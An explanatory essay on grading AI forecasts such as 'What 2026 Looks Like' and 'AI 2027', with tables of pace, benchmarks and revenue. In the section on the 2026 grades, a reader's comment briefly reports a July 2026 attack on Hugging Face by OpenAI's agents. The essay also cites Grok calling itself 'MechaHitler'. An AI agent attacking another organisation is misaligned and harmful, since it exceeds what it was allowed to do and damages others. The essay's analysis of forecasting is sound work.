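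The difficulty score stops authors from earning high marks by predicting the obvious, but multiplying it by correctness rewards bold guesses. A claim of difficulty 5 that has a 30% chance of being clearly right, and is otherwise wrong, scores 3 on average (0.3 × 2 × 5), while a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right scores only 2. Wrong claims score 0 however wild they are, so an author could raise the average by adding difficult claims that are probably wrong. Graders should therefore also report correctness separately.

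They should also score technical and social claims separately, and leave a claim open until its deadline. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a long AI forecast that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. It leaves open his prediction that models will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, because 18 months remained. It also does not count AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because the highest estimate it cites was about $60 billion a year, compared with the roughly $100 billion he had sketched.

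A right-or-wrong score treats an event that comes six months late like one that never comes. To tell them apart, a grader can estimate the *pace* of events relative to the story. Suppose someone wrote the story about insurance clerks at the start of 2026 and had most large insurers using a claims agent by the end of 2027. If insurers get there in mid-2028, the change took 30 months instead of 24, so events moved at 80% of the story's pace. Where the story gives a figure for a fixed date, the grader can instead divide the actual change by the predicted change.

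### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

The LessWrong grader reached these verdicts:

| Year | Claims graded | Clearly right | Clearly wrong | Unclear or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All three years | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

(The post itself gives totals of 6 wrong and 8 unclear, which is an adding mistake.)

The share of claims that were clearly right fell from 78% to 50% and then 44%, which is still a good record for a story written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One would expect a decline, since each year builds on guesses about the year before. But there are so few claims that changing a single verdict can move a year's share by around ten points. Every clear miss had a difficulty of at least 3, so none contradicted what experts already agreed on.

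The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo. The reported average correctness is 1.43, but the table gives 1.34. Neither problem changes the general picture, but small differences in such scores don't mean much.

Kokotajlo went over the story in his interview with Collier. His best predictions were about the order in which the technology would develop. In the story, models that predict text become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, then work in groups whose members call on one another and check the results. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. At each stage he asked what the obvious next step would be, and he thinks he was lucky with the exact years. He also predicted the American restrictions on chip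 exports to China, but they began in 2022, two years earlier than he predicted, so a strict grader would call that a near miss.

Kokotajlo's clearest miss was his prediction of a divided internet. In the story, liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology by 2026, and a coalition that includes Mormons builds its own internet. In reality, Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo thinks he went wrong by assuming that the trend of technology companies moderating political speech in a left-leaning way would continue. Instead, some companies became more neutral and others began to support Donald Trump.

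He now thinks he was probably wrong about AI propaganda too, but he is less certain, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. A grader could give this prediction a 1, but near misses such as the chip controls also get a 1. A separate category for claims that nobody can check would be better.

Other misses had little to do with politics. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories too soon, and he predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also predicted that companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Meta built a strong Diplomacy player in 2022, three years before one appears in the story. Capable agents did arrive in 2025, but companies had trained them on maths, coding and web research. Claims about causes therefore need to be graded separately from claims about outcomes, because a reader who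 used the story to decide which research to follow would have watched the wrong field, even though the story was right about the outcome.

Kokotajlo also underestimated adoption. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. The LessWrong grader, who skimmed the claims without counting them, had the sense that technical ones had done better than those about society. But the misses include factories and video games as well as politics, and some of the social predictions were too cautious.

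### How fast events moved through *AI 2027*

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside review, found that essentially every prediction *AI 2027* made for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about a month behind the story. That lag matters because *AI 2027* had come out only in April. If events took six months to cover five months of the story, they were moving at about 83% of its pace. At that rate, the events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen more than six months late.

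The authors use the story as a yardstick in the same way. They compare it with events, and if events are following roughly the same course, they estimate how fast and move their forecasts accordingly. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. The results varied a great deal:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
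|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in software. The best score was 72% at the start of the scenario, which predicted a rise of 13 points. The actual rise was 2.5 points, about a fifth as much. The figures for revenue and valuation point in opposite directions. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and took about six months to reach a value that the scenario's company reached in about two.

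Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. The largest training run may have been an exception. The team thought no company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but was very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

The forecast's grade depends on which curve is compared with METR's measurements. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the forecasting team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrectly drawn curve the team had circulated. Authors can avoid such confusion by saving their numerical predictions in one dated file on the day they publish.

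The hardest result to interpret was *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up work on AI software. After publication, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, partly because experienced programmers in a controlled trial by METR took longer when they could use AI tools. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start. The AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

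Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a scenario uplift rises from 1.3 to 1.5 over a year, and later evidence shows that it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. A grader who compares changes would give the scenario full marks, because uplift rose by 0.2 as predicted. One who compares levels would see no progress, because uplift only reached the level where the scenario began. Comparing changes is a fairer test of whether the author understood the speed of change, but the level matters more for predicting when AI will take over AI research, since a company that starts further back has further to go.

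The team judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent by having it book a trip, a task much like the story's burrito order, and few people used the agent. Coding agents were if anything slightly more reliable than expected. The team admits that some of these predictions were easy to get right, because the story's account of how companies train models was already true when the story was published.

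Counting right answers also gives too little weight to the mistake about the lead. The slowdown ending depends on that lead, so this mistake casts more doubt on the later part of the story than a low benchmark score does.

### What the average hides

The 65% figure depends on how the team combined its results. Seven of its 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, so a simple average would largely reflect that category. The team therefore averaged within each category first, then across categories. A simple average of the individual predictions' scores gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

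Suppose the seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, at 100%, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, are at 50%. The same results average 73% over predictions but 60% over the five categories.

The choice can shift a forecast by almost a year. The story's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates:

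| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The team's reason for preferring categories is sensible, because its main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, and measures of capability bear on that more directly. The choice is also evidence of the team's honesty, since leading with 84% would have made it look more accurate.

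But authors who grade themselves make many smaller decisions that outsiders can't easily check. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The team listed this as a possible counterexample but left it undecided, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had partly provoked this. That is defensible, though a hostile grader would have marked the prediction wrong. A reader also complained that the team said the leading company was up to two months ahead but didn't name it.

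The table's arithmetic also assumes a constant pace. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and allowing for that moved the estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues set their story in a year that was earlier than their medians, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were too optimistic about speed. A forecaster whose median for the start of the takeoff was the middle of 2028 expected the events that take 21 months in the story to take 39, which is a pace of 54%. A pace of 65% was faster than that. The comparison is rough, since a late median may reflect obstacles that the forecaster expects only near the end. Still, a grader should compare events with the author's stated probabilities as well as with the story.

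### New grades in August and November 2026

The team's forecasts moved in both directions while it was grading. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By April he had moved his median date for an AI that automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

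*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 16 August 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. At a pace of 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The benchmark predictions included one of the story's worst results, while most of the computing predictions had done well. The team also began to grade uplift from public models separately from uplift inside AI companies. A grader would have to apply the August method to the February data to compare the two dates properly.

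The AI Futures Project called its prediction of how much AI would be on people's minds "our biggest predictive error". The team's chosen survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

Readers of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argued about that. One trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. This reader said most of the public either didn't hear about the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents or dismissed it as hype. Another reader proposed leaving public awareness out of the estimate of pace, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves.

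Public awareness belongs in a separate grade, but it should still be graded. In *AI 2027*, public anger helps decide whether the company slows down, so a public that pays less attention than predicted affects the plot. It is also generally risky to remove a measure after it has produced a bad result, and a grader who does so should publish the figure with and without it.

The August review found the story's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 more of a miss. In the story, China's government merges its companies' AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The team, who say they aren't experts on China, thought they would have heard if that had happened.

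They were happier with a claim that Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. One copy of the post cites a gap of about seven months and another about four, and in both they write that the prediction seems basically right. In the second, they add that the index behind the figure may understate the gap. Either judgement is reasonable, but if the prediction passes at both four and seven months, the test isn't very demanding. Stating a range in 2025 would have avoided the problem.

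The newest comparison covers a single measure, how much AI is speeding up an AI company's progress. After its investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* doesn't reach that figure until five months later. In August, even the fastest version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

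AI's contribution to research had been one of the story's weakest predictions, but on this evidence it was ahead of the story. However, the earlier grading estimated AI's effect on software research, while the new one estimates its effect on a company's overall progress. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, and the lower end would probably erase the five-month lead. The team was writing quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

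The authors now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies were already describing such acceleration. If one report can move the best guess by years, the earlier grades must have left the date very uncertain.

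### People who forecast the same year without a story

Scenarios can be compared with the numerical forecasts in the AI 2025 survey. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast several benchmarks, risk ratings and social measures for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The research institute Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals in its review of the results. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

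The last column below divides the actual change by the change that the median forecaster expected, so 100% means exactly on pace. (The starting points include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time the survey opened.)

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
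| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call computers or technological advances the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | about 14% |

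The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, and the two worst results in the table are for revenue and public opinion. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as its starting point. By the end of that year the real total was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

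The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. By a common measure, the average squared error, these forecasts score 0.26 (the average of 0.4², 0.35² and 0.7²), where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but the forecasters did much worse here than on benchmarks.

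*AI 2027* and the survey can be compared on only a few points. Both overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario did better on revenue. It projected $18 billion for its leading company alone, more than the median forecaster expected from three companies together, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. *AI 2027* had the advantage of coming out in April 2025, when more recent figures were available.

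So there is little sign that writing a story made the near-term numbers worse, or much better. The two groups held similar views about AI, and Lifland helped with Epoch's review, so their shared mistakes aren't independent. A survey of economists or trade unionists might have made different mistakes.

### Do social forecasts generally turn out worse?

Epoch suggests that forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That would explain the poor social forecasts better than a general tendency to exaggerate, because forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, which depends on how many people and firms pay for AI, while overestimating public concern. Kokotajlo's 2021 story also has too few users and too much political upheaval.

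Older forecasts suggest that some technical predictions are no easier. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list includes pocket telephones and home computers, but also artificial moons to light large areas at night. A panel graded the list for a study that Richard Albright published in 2002. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communications had come true in time, but fewer than half of those in other fields had. Albright attributed the difference largely to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing.

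Every item on that list is a technology, so the study can't compare technical forecasts with social ones. It does show a wide gap between technologies with a dependable trend behind them and those without one. To be dependable, a trend has to be well measured and also continue at roughly its old rate. AI companies' revenue was well measured in 2024 and still surprised nearly everyone.

Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) compares early predictions about the telephone and its effects on society with what happened. Some were very good. In 1878, when most telephones were on private lines between two places, Alexander Graham Bell described a network in which a central office would connect homes, shops and businesses. His forecast was partly a plan, because he was trying to raise money to build the network. Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge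 with an understanding of who would pay for the service. Kokotajlo's regret about not working out the economics of video games reflects the same lesson.

The telephone's wider effects were harder to foresee because they went in opposite directions. It helped families live in suburbs far from the office, but it also helped companies crowd their staff into skyscrapers, where without telephones messengers would have filled the lifts. A forecaster in 1880 could have made a good case for either effect and missed the other.

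In Arb's work on science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. On the same scale, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* averaged 1.43 and 3.37. But Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo was looking at most three years ahead in the part that the reader graded. Asimov's scores are also averages over all his predictions, so they can't show whether he understood machines better than he understood people.

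In these records, forecasters do best on quantities with a steady trend, and more technical quantities than social ones have had such a trend. They do worse when the result depends on the choices of companies, voters or governments, and they can err in either direction.

That test has barely begun for *AI 2027*. Its account of 2025 includes little about ordinary life, so the grades for that year mostly cover its claims about technology and business. Its boldest claims about the public can't be checked until 2027. By October of that year, 20% of Americans in the story call AI the country's most important problem. The survey figure for computers and technology was 0.625% at the end of 2025, and it would have to double five times in 22 months to reach 20%.
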